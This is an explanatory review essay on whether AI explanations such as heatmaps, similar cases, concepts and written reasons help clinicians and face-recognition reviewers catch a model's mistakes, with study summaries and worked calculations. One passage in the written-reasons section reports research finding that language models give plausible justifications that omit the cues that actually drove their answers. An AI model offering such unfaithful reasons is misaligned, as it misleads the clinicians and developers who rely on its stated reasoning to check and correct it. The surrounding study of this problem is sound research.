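Here $p$ is the share of cases the software gets right, and the other two terms are the changes in clinicians' accuracy on its right and wrong outputs. If $p$ is 0.9, a gain of one percentage point on right outputs offsets a loss of nine points on wrong ones. As $p$ rises, changes in accuracy on wrong outputs have less effect on the average.

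Something similar to the invented example happened in a real study of knee injuries, although it tested AI without heatmaps. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn ligament in 200 MRI scans. The clinicians read every scan twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and confidence level and once without. The published breakdown of these 8,000 pairs of readings gives the following accuracy:

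| | AI right (91% of readings) | AI wrong (9%) | All readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 88% | 77% | 87.2% |
| Clinician with AI | 99% | 67% | 96.4% |

The AI made clinicians much more accurate overall, but less accurate on the scans it got wrong. In 132 readings, a clinician gave the right diagnosis alone and a wrong one after seeing the AI's wrong answer. These readings made up 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians still made with the AI. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, since clinicians also went from wrong to right in 0.8% of readings despite a wrong answer from the AI.

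Automation bias affected both specialists and trainees, even though Wang and colleagues had shown them examples of wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely completely on the software. The researchers suggest hiding the AI's diagnosis when its score falls in the range where it misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimate that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but they calculated that figure from the same readings they had used to choose the range, so it needs testing on new ones.

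Marks on an image can make automation bias worse. Older software for reading mammograms drew marks over suspicious areas. In several experiments, people missed more cancers with the software than without it when the mark was in the wrong place, possibly because a bright mark captures attention automatically. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this explanation by replacing the mark with a text message beside the image, such as "Cancer Present". Overall, their 152 participants, who were not medical experts, still missed more cancers when the message failed to report one and raised more false alarms when it wrongly reported one. Leaving out heatmaps would therefore not eliminate automation bias, though a badly placed heatmap might add to it.

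### What 51 studies measured

A systematic review by Ud Din and colleagues, published in May 2026, covers studies up to November 2025. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured effects on clinicians' decisions, 23 reported an improvement. However, the review accepted comparisons with either AI without an explanation or no AI at all. A study could therefore count as evidence for explanations even if most of the improvement came from the AI's answer.

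One of the 23 was a 2024 trial by Jin and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. According to the review, the surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The 0.8-percentage-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. When the heatmap led surgeons to change their answers, 31% of the changes were wrong.

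In 21 of the 51 studies, clinicians gave opinions or checked heatmaps by eye, and nobody recorded whether the explanations changed a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight studies to have a low risk of bias. Their method automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as being at high risk of bias, which is strict but reasonable because a few people's habits could decide the result of such a small study.

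The six studies that explicitly tested safety had much less favourable results than the rest. Two found a benefit, but both used explanations other than heatmaps, which made clinicians compare alternatives. One had mixed results, one found no effect and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included mistakes. That agreement is worrying, but it does not show how often the same clinicians would have agreed without explanations.

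The review contains some inconsistencies and errors. Its risk-of-bias categories add up to 52 studies instead of 51. Its total of 861 clinicians includes 118 participants it elsewhere describes as non-experts, and their study is one of the eight with a low risk of bias. It also reports that a trial with geneticists found high satisfaction with heatmaps, although the participants rated them negatively.

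### Adding a heatmap to the AI's answer

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 31 medical geneticists looked at 18 photos of children's faces and decided whether each child had one of five genetic syndromes or none. The AI was right about 12 photos and wrong about six. The researchers randomly assigned 18 of the geneticists to see only the AI's probabilities after diagnosing each photo unaided. The other 13 saw the probabilities along with a heatmap and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

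| Change after seeing the AI's output | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, answer only | +19.0 points | −21.3 points |
| Accuracy, answer and heatmap | +14.6 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, answer only | +0.30 | −0.06 |
| Confidence, answer and heatmap | +0.41 | −0.15 |

Wrong answers from the AI did almost the same damage in both groups. However, the trial was too small to prove that heatmaps make no difference. The standard deviations for wrong answers were 25.6 points in the heatmap group and 23.4 in the other, so an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups is

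$$0.8\pm2.05\sqrt{\frac{25.6^2}{13}+\frac{23.4^2}{18}}\approx0.8\pm18\text{ points}$$

Heatmaps might therefore have prevented most of the damage or nearly doubled it.

The confidence ratings are more encouraging. Geneticists who saw heatmaps gained more confidence when the AI was right, and lost more when it was wrong, than those who didn't. The differences were small and uncertain, and the experiment made everyone choose a diagnosis. But lower confidence could matter in a clinic, where a geneticist with doubts would normally look for more information about the patient.

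A heatmap can contain a clue to the model's mistake that clinicians find hard to use. In one photo, the child had Kabuki syndrome, but the AI gave 22q11.2 deletion syndrome a probability of 89.5%. The heatmap highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic shape in Kabuki syndrome. Geneticists who saw it had less confidence in the wrong answer, yet their accuracy fell further than that of the group without heatmaps. An expert on the research team thought that many clinicians might not know what the eyebrow shape indicated.

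A smaller trial by Natali and colleagues (2023) also found no benefit. Ud Din and colleagues report that adding coloured heatmaps to an AI's predictions did not make 16 orthopaedists' diagnoses more accurate.

In a breast cancer trial, accuracy fell when the software gave more detail. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians to label breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone and then used four versions of the software, with ten images for each:

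| What the software showed | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 73.6% |
| Label and probabilities | 74.1% |
| Label, probabilities and tumour location | 66.3% |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% |

Clinicians performed better with every version than without AI, but significantly worse with the last two than with the label alone. They also took longer to use the most detailed version and found it harder to understand.

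This is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it seems. The marks came from a network trained to outline tumours, so they showed where that network predicted the tumour was, not what had influenced the label. All the clinicians also used the versions in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the drop, although practice should have helped them.

Ud Din and colleagues count Rezaeian and colleagues' trial among the six that tested safety, but Rezaeian and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. Clinicians agreed with the AI slightly less often when they used the most detailed version, so they may have rejected more of its right answers, which would be a different problem from automation bias.

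### When researchers make the AI wrong

Some researchers deliberately give participants wrong outputs so that there are enough mistakes to study. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) did this in an experiment with 92 radiologists, who made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. According to Ud Din and colleagues, heatmaps, with or without numerical information, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

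The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so Ud Din and colleagues left the experiment out of their main analysis. The experiment does not measure how well Grad-CAM or any other attribution method works, but it suggests that adding an overlay is not enough to make radiologists more critical. They might react differently to a heatmap that highlighted something plainly irrelevant, such as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray.

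Jabbour and colleagues tested a systematically biased model in a randomised trial, summarised in JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two of the nine came without AI, to measure the participants' unaided accuracy (Physician's Weekly, 2023).

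A standard model improved the participants' accuracy, while the biased one reduced it. Commonly used image-based explanations did not reduce the harm. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572 participants, while MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports more than 450. By either count, the trial was far larger than the one with geneticists. Jabbour told MDedge that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce such harms, although nobody had shown that they do.

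The participants worked from written cases and could not examine the patient or order another test, so the trial is a better guide to how people judge an AI's output than to what would happen to a patient. Still, supporters hope heatmaps will expose systematic bias in a model, and this is strong evidence that ordinary clinicians often do not notice it.

One reason may be that clinicians do not study the heatmap more closely when the model is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), in which physicians paid no more attention to such explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A clinician usually has no signal that a particular output is wrong, and examining every heatmap carefully would use some of the time the software is supposed to save.

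### A heatmap before the diagnosis

Rainey and colleagues also separated the heatmap from the AI's answer, but they did it by showing the heatmap first. They gave 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones up to three examinations each of an arm, hand or shoulder. Participants decided whether anything was wrong with the bones, then looked at the AI's heatmap and decided again. They saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence only after the second decision.

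The model had performed well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in this study, which gave participants plenty of mistakes to catch:

| | Images only | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the stated diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 3.5 points after the heatmap and by another 1.3 after the diagnosis, though these changes were not statistically significant.

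On examinations that showed an injury or disease, the heatmap significantly reduced accuracy, from an average of 65.9% across the two groups to 57.6%. Accuracy then rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis. Students' accuracy fell the most after the heatmap, from 63.3% to 50.7%. They were also more likely than qualified radiographers to say that the heatmap had changed their minds (23.5% against 14.3%).

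A heatmap without a diagnosis is hard to interpret. A bright patch over the wrist might mean that the model detected a fracture there, or that it ruled one out because the wrist looked healthy. Most products would show the diagnosis too, so this study is better evidence about heatmaps alone than about what they add to an AI's answer. Also, 43% of participants used a phone, and the poor viewing conditions may partly explain why accuracy was so low from the start.

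### Studies in which heatmaps seemed to help

The most favourable results come from *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026). Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time. The heatmaps also matched the radiologists' own markings well. The brightest point lay on the lesion 91% of the time, and very few lesions went unmarked.

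A heatmap this well placed could help a tired radiologist find a small nodule, but the study does not show how much of the improvement came from the heatmaps. The radiologists read the images first without heatmaps and then again with them, so they could have been faster and more accurate the second time because they had already seen the images. Nady and colleagues also do not say whether the radiologists could see the AI's answer during the first reading. If they could not, the answer may have helped more than the heatmap.

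The study provides even less evidence about whether heatmaps help radiologists catch errors. One version of the model made only seven mistakes on a test set of 912 images, and the final version was more accurate. Radiologists who always agreed with either version would have scored nearly 100%. The images also came from only 24 patients, 38 from each, so they varied much less than their number suggests.

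Ud Din and colleagues mention two other before-and-after studies, one with nine participants and one with four, in which accuracy improved after clinicians received explanations of this kind. Both studies had a high risk of bias, and with only four radiologists, one person performing unusually well can change the average considerably.

Finer or better-placed heatmaps might help clinicians more. In a study by Famiglini and colleagues (2024), 16 clinicians were more accurate with maps from a network's earlier layers, which have finer grids, than with maps from its later layers. In another study, ten radiologists complained that heatmaps marked the wrong places on prostate scans. Supporters can reasonably argue that trials of coarse or badly placed heatmaps do not rule out a benefit from good ones. But even a well-placed heatmap helps a clinician catch a mistake only if it looks different when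 the model is wrong.

### Use in hospitals

Experiments can exaggerate or understate the effect of heatmaps, because participants know they are being studied and no patient is waiting. Only four of the 51 studies took place in clinical practice. In one, Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while they treated patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, despite the model's high accuracy.

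The physicians may have ignored useful advice, or they may already have had better evidence from examining the patient. The finding also covers the whole tool, so it does not isolate the heatmap's effect. But it shows that a clinician can have a heatmap on the screen without using it to make a decision.

Liu and colleagues (2025) got a better result with software that graded the narrowing of neck arteries in ultrasound videos and displayed Grad-CAM heatmaps as it worked. According to Ud Din and colleagues, diagnosis improved significantly across three centres. This is good evidence that a tool with heatmaps can work in practice, but the improvement may again have come mostly from the tool's predictions rather than its heatmaps.

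Researchers could test what heatmaps add in a hospital by showing clinicians the AI's answer for every patient but the heatmap for only a random half. They would then have to follow the patients long enough to learn which answers had been wrong. None of the 51 studies measured patients' later outcomes or whether clinicians became better at using explanations over time.

### What clinicians say and what they do

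Clinicians often approve of heatmaps when asked about them. Ud Din and colleagues report that 97 clinicians from several specialties, surveyed about Grad-CAM heatmaps, found them easy to understand and trustworthy. But another study tested 27 eye doctors on six kinds of explanation and found that they often understood less than they thought.

The geneticists gave heatmaps an average usefulness score of −0.44 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.54 for the AI's probabilities. Seven of the 11 who left comments said the tools had not helped. Geneticists tended to rate a heatmap as slightly more useful when their diagnosis had improved, but the correlation was only 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match, so ratings were a poor guide to whether the heatmap had helped.

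Researchers still study clinicians' opinions partly because hospitals will not use software that clinicians reject. Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, studied whether any of five heatmap methods would make doctors more willing to accept software for grading prostate cancer. Acceptance is a sensible aim when the software is right, but a heatmap that makes doctors more willing to accept a wrong answer puts the patient at risk.

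Another survey, *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed surgeons a still frame from pituitary surgery on which an AI had outlined the anatomy, with five ways of explaining the AI's output, including a heatmap and a certainty score. The results can help a manufacturer design a screen that surgeons like, but they cannot show whether surgeons would notice a wrongly placed outline during an operation.

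People are also bad at noticing their own automation bias. Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 of the 40 clinicians after the knee study, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them. One said that its mistakes were obvious. To find out whether heatmaps help its radiologists catch a model's mistakes, a hospital therefore has to count the mistakes they catch with and without heatmaps.

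## Do examples, concepts or written reasons help more?

Trials have found little sign that heatmaps help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason, arguing that an explanation of any kind improves a decision only if it lets the person check the model's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer.

### The cost of checking

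Their example is software that reports that a maze has a way out and draws the route. Finding a route can take minutes, but following the drawn one takes seconds, and a line that crosses a wall is plainly wrong. The check can only confirm that there is a way out, because the maze may still have a good route when the software draws a bad one.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and a confidence score. This pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, when the results were already known.

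*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI. Explanations led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers on harder mazes, but made no difference on easy ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned more money.

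A simple calculation shows why the effort matters. Let $t_a$ be the time a person needs to do the task alone, $t_c$ the time to check the explanation, and $q$ the share of the AI's answers that are wrong. Someone who checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones spends $t_c+q\,t_a$ on average, which saves time only if

$$t_c<(1-q)\,t_a$$

Suppose a radiologist needs 60 seconds to read an X-ray and the software is wrong about 10% of them. Checking the software's answer saves time only if it takes less than 54 seconds. A heatmap over the lower lung shows her where to look, but she still has to do most of the original job, deciding whether the cloudy patch there is pneumonia and searching the rest of the image for anything the software missed.

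Fok and Weld describe two further problems. A model can be wrong for a believable reason, such as a real cloudy patch that pneumonia didn't cause. It can also be right for a bad reason. If the heatmap for a pneumonia diagnosis highlights a metal token, the radiologist has reason to reject the model's reasoning, but the patient may still have pneumonia, so the radiologist has to make the diagnosis without the model's help.

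### When a lesion is hard to find but easy to recognise

By this argument, marking a spot should help most when the disease is hard to find but easy to recognise. Early diabetic retinopathy is a good candidate because its lesions are tiny. Djoumessi and colleagues tested their version of BagNet, the patch-based network, with six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper. The doctors judged 60 retinal images in each of three conditions. In the third, the software drew up to 12 boxes around the patches that contributed most to its score. The researchers chose the images so that the network was right about exactly 75% of them.

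| | Doctor alone | With the AI's answer and confidence | With answer, confidence and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The boxes clearly saved time. They also seemed to help with mild disease, as the cost argument predicts, but the gain over the AI's answer alone was not statistically significant.

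When the network was wrong, the boxes had no detectable effect on the doctors' accuracy. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the model's errors did not harm the doctors' decisions, but this is too strong. Six doctors reading the 15 images that the network got wrong give only 90 readings per condition, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The doctors also decided faster on these images with the boxes, which may mean that they looked less carefully.

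A box can mislead even a doctor who checks it. Two clinicians examined 30 images that the network had confidently but wrongly classified as diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, but these were too few or too mild for a diagnosis.

### Similar past cases

Clinicians can check a diagnosis made by software by comparing the patient's image with images from earlier patients whose diagnoses are known. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes software that diagnoses a chest X-ray, then shows unaltered X-rays labelled with the same diagnosis. If they look nothing like the patient's X-ray, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the software's diagnosis. Clinicians became more accurate with this method, especially radiologists who were unsure of their own diagnosis.

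The choice of images matters, however. If software picks the pneumonia X-rays that most resemble the patient's, the match will look convincing even when the patient has something else. *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) describes software that avoids this by showing similar cases for each of two possible diagnoses and leaving the choice to the clinician. According to Ud Din and colleagues, accuracy among 16 clinicians rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a small but statistically significant gain, and specialists benefited most.

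Fok and Weld use mazes to illustrate why showing alternatives might help. If software picks one of three exits as the nearest and draws only the route to it, a person still cannot tell whether another exit is nearer. If it drew the shortest route to each exit, the person could tell at a glance. Fok and Weld predicted this but did not test it.

A trial of prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with stored parts of training images, had less encouraging results. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Each assessed 65 images alone, 65 with the model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and its prototypes.

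| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and prototypes | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The improvement from the prototypes was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with them. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. None of the participant traits known beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, unlike the geneticists who rated heatmaps. Clinicians do not normally estimate a fetus's age by eye, so they may have deferred to the model more than they would in their usual work.

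Prototypes can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study by Gallée and colleagues (2024) in which prototypes and scores for named features raised six clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

### Arguments for and against a diagnosis

Software can also show reasons for and against a diagnosis. Ten clinicians saw both in a 2025 experiment by Cabitza and colleagues. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians diagnosed more accurately than with a single prediction, and that their trust better matched the AI's reliability.

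Cabitza's team calls this approach "frictional AI" because it makes the clinician stop and think. This is compatible with the argument that checking should take little effort if the extra thought goes into comparing alternatives that the software has already laid out. But Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who were forced to think before accepting an AI's advice followed less of the right advice as well as less of the wrong advice.

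### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how an X-ray would have to look for the model to change its answer. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) made such images for a pneumonia classifier that classified 91.7% of test X-rays correctly.

They trained two image generators, one to turn healthy X-rays into X-rays with pneumonia and one to do the reverse. Two further networks learned to tell generated images from real ones, which pushed the generators to produce realistic results. The generators worked to reduce a total penalty:

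$$L=L_{\text{real}}+10\,L_{\text{cycle}}+L_{\text{identity}}+L_{\text{classifier}}$$

$L_{\text{real}}$ penalises images that look fake. $L_{\text{cycle}}$ penalises changes that the other generator cannot undo, which protects the patient's ribs and heart from needless alteration. $L_{\text{identity}}$ penalises any change to an image that already belongs to the target class. The last term ties the result to the model. For a healthy X-ray with pneumonia added, it is

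$$L_{\text{classifier}}=(p_{\text{healthy}}-0)^2+(p_{\text{pneumonia}}-1)^2$$

where each $p$ is the classifier's probability for the generated image. If the classifier gives pneumonia 70%, the penalty is $0.3^2+0.3^2=0.18$. At 95% it is only 0.005. With this term, 94.7% of the generated images changed the classifier's answer, compared with 37.8% without it.

Such an image shows a radiologist what kind of change matters, for example a cloudy patch that clears, whereas a heatmap shows only the location. But the generator also learns what pneumonia X-rays generally look like, so it may alter features that the classifier does not use. If the classifier's answer changes, the alterations together were enough to change it, but some of them may have had no effect.

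Mertes and colleagues compared these images with heatmaps from LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They randomly assigned 118 people to one of the three methods and showed them 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier had got wrong. Participants could move a slider to blend the original into the explanation, then predicted the classifier's answer. The counterfactual group predicted it far more accurately than either heatmap group. They were also better at identifying cloudiness in the lungs as what the classifier responded to, while people with heatmaps often named organs or regions instead.

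Only eight of the 118 participants had any experience in health care. The task also favoured counterfactuals, because the altered image represents the opposite of the classifier's answer. If the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the classifier must have predicted pneumonia. The heatmaps gave no such clue. The experiment is good evidence that counterfactuals help lay people understand what a model predicted and roughly why, which could be useful to patients. It does not show that clinicians would catch more errors, since predicting the model's answer is different from judging whether it is right.

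The counterfactual group trusted the system more than the LRP group did, which is worrying because the system was wrong on half of the X-rays they saw. Mertes and colleagues doubt that their images suit experts, who may find the changes exaggerated. They suggest training the generator to stop altering an image just after the system's answer changes, but have not tested this thoroughly.

### Concepts in ultrasound and prostate scans

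Named concepts are easiest to check when they refer to something plainly visible. Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, built a concept bottleneck model that judges whether an ultrasound image is good enough for measuring a fetus. It outlines the anatomy and scores features such as symmetry and magnification. A sonographer who reads that the magnification is too low can check this and take another picture if needed.

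Bashir and colleagues asked 46 clinicians from six hospitals to rate the model's output on 12 images. The clinicians called the concept scores useful in 75.0% of ratings and the outlines useful in 72.4%. Trainees found the scores useful less often than experts did (66.7% against 80.1%). Clinicians also tended to find the output less useful when the image was poor. The researchers did not measure whether the advice led to better scans, so these ratings show only how useful clinicians found it.

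Three studies of prostate MRI come closer to comparing concepts with heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues report that Gulum and colleagues tested attribution methods twice, with ten radiologists each time. In 2022, the explanations did not improve the detection of suspicious areas. In 2024, the radiologists rated the explanations poorly, mainly because the explanations marked the wrong places. Hamm and colleagues (2023) gave seven radiologists an interactive explanation based on concepts. The radiologists' understanding and trust improved, and so did their accuracy on a standard scale for how suspicious a lesion looks.

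Ud Din and colleagues take this contrast as support for concepts. It is only suggestive, because no radiologist in these studies used both kinds of explanation on the same scans with the same model. Hamm's team may just have had a better model, and heatmaps that mark the wrong places are weak evidence of how useful accurate ones would be.

### Written reasons

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can generate a written reason, such as "The right lower lung is cloudy, which suggests pneumonia." This gives a radiologist more to check than a heatmap does, because it names a place and a finding. A vaguer sentence, such as "The appearance is consistent with infection", gives her almost nothing to check but may sound just as authoritative.

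*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations, heatmaps and a combination of the two for chest X-rays. Both the AI's answers and its explanations were sometimes wrong. The 85 health-care practitioners in the study relied too much on the AI when they had only the text, and adding a heatmap reduced this overreliance. One possible reason is that a heatmap can help readers notice errors in the text, such as when it highlights the left lung but the text describes the right. The result suggests that heatmaps are not always less useful than other forms of explanation.

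A larger experiment found better results for text. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, collected 2,020 assessments from radiologists who reviewed patient cases with images. Explanations that set out the reasoning step by step helped most, raising accuracy by about 12% compared with no AI and by about 7% compared with the AI's diagnosis alone. A list of several possible diagnoses helped less. These averages do not show how accurate the radiologists were when the AI was wrong.

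A model's written reasons may not reflect what produced its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested language models with prompts in which the correct answer to every example question was option A. The models then chose A more often for new questions and gave plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (Balasubramanian et al., 2025) extended such tests to models that read images. These models rarely mentioned subtle cues in the image that had influenced them, but mentioned explicit cues in the text more often.

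Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters less than ease of checking when someone is making a single decision. A sentence that points a radiologist to a real cloudy patch can help her patient even if the model responded to a hospital's metal token instead. But the same sentence would hide the model's reliance on the token from her and from the developer who needs to fix it.

### Are these forms better than heatmaps?

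Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistently positive results for examples, and promising ones for concepts. But the evidence is thin. Only 11 of the 51 studies they reviewed used examples, and six used concepts. The strongest study of examples, by Mertes and colleagues, included almost no clinicians. The review also groups Gallée and colleagues' unfavourable study of prototypes and feature scores with attribution methods, which makes heatmaps look worse and the alternatives look better.

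The best reason to expect more from examples, concepts or written reasons is that some of them make an answer easier to check. Whether they do depends as much on the task as on the form of explanation. Bounding boxes suit tiny lesions, while showing similar cases may suit a finding that is easy to locate but hard to name.

Settling the matter would take larger trials. Suppose clinicians catch 60% of a model's errors with heatmaps and 70% with similar cases. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group needs about

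$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.7\times0.3)}{(0.7-0.6)^2}\approx353$$

readings of wrong outputs, nearly four times as many as each condition of the retinopathy study had. Twenty clinicians per group with 18 wrong outputs each would provide 360. The real requirement is higher, because one clinician's readings tend to resemble one another.

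## Do explanations help people check faces, road scenes and everyday images?

A radiologist who doubts the software can look for other signs of disease, but an officer reviewing a face search may have only two photographs to compare. The software chose the second photograph because it resembles the first, and the resemblance is likely to be closer when the database is larger.

### How many candidates are strangers

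Suppose police search a million photos of different people, with a threshold at which photos of two different people match once in a million comparisons. According to Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, modern systems can do even better than this on good images while missing fewer than 1% of true matches. Still, with $N$ photos and a false-match rate of $f$, each search returns on average

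$$N\times f=1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=1$$

stranger. If the wanted person is in the database half the time, and the software then finds them 99% of the time, the share of returned candidates who are the right person is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.99}{0.5\times0.99+1}\approx33\%$$

With ten million photos, it is about 5%. The reviewer therefore has to reject most of the candidates.

Edakoth and colleagues tested how well 801 untrained volunteers could judge whether two photos show the same person. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs of high-quality photos, nine of which showed two different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as similar. When the scores were in a range that strangers reach between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 comparisons, volunteers accepted 8.5% of these pairs as the same person. In the highest range, which strangers reach between once in 100,000 and once in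 a million comparisons, they accepted 21%. They recognised only 67% of the true matches.

A stricter threshold leaves fewer false matches, but the remaining ones are harder to spot. The paper says that detection dropped by more than half at the strictest setting, but its own figures show a drop from 91.5% to 79%, while the share of missed errors more than doubled.

If reviewers this accurate checked the candidates from the million-photo search, the share of approved candidates who were the right person would be

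$$\frac{0.495\times0.67}{0.495\times0.67+1\times0.21}\approx61\%$$

About four in ten approved candidates would still be the wrong person. This is a rough estimate. The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs, which makes reviewers look worse, but surveillance footage is usually much poorer than the photos they used.

How often volunteers accepted false matches also depended on the algorithm. In the strictest range, the published figures imply that they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms and 29% from another, although all the algorithms had similar accuracy. A police force could therefore choose software partly by how easily reviewers catch its mistakes.

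### How a displayed answer changes the reviewer's judgement

Unlike the volunteers, a police reviewer knows that software has matched the faces. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured the effect of that knowledge with 343 people and 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some participants saw each pair with a label that was presented as the decision of a computer or another person.

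| Label | True matches accepted | Pairs of different people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person. Howard and colleagues then separated participants' ability to tell the pairs apart, $d'$, from how much likeness they required before answering "same", $c$:

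$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is the share of true matches accepted, $F$ is the share of pairs of different people accepted, and $z$ converts each share to a position on a bell curve. $d'$ was 1.24 with the label "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", a difference that could be due to chance. But $c$ was 0.05 with "same person" and 0.27 with "different people". People could distinguish the faces about equally well with either label, but they required less likeness to accept a match when the label was "same person".

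A useful explanation of a face match would raise $d'$. One that merely reassures the reviewer would lower $c$, so the reviewer would accept more true matches and more false ones.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested the effect of adding a similarity percentage to the software's answer. They showed 75 people 160 pairs, each with an answer of "match" or "mismatch", and included the percentage for half of the pairs. It raised overall accuracy by only 1.13% and did not help when the software's answer was wrong. It also made people more certain of their decisions.

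Most of the wrong answers had similarity scores close to the threshold, so participants could have used the percentage as a warning, but they did not. Labelling such cases as uncertain might work better, but the experiment did not test this. Participants also had little reason to be careful, since their mistakes had no consequences.

### Trained examiners

People who use face recognition software every day are not necessarily good at checking its results. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people using a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the system's lists of possible matches for adults, and passport officers who used the system in their work did no better than students.

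Specialists do better. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a test in which students averaged more than 30% errors and professional groups less than 10%. Experts also differ in speed and in which answer they favour. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* found that forensic examiners work slowly and favour neither answer. "Super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, decide quickly and are more inclined to say "same person". Wrongly saying "same person" is the more dangerous mistake in a criminal investigation.

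Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, examined when it helps to combine a person's judgement with an algorithm's. They used ratings of 84 pairs by 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners, and averaged each person's ratings with the algorithm's scores. The combination tended to beat the better of the two only if their accuracies were close:

$$|\text{AUC}_{\text{person}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{algorithm}}|\le0.092$$

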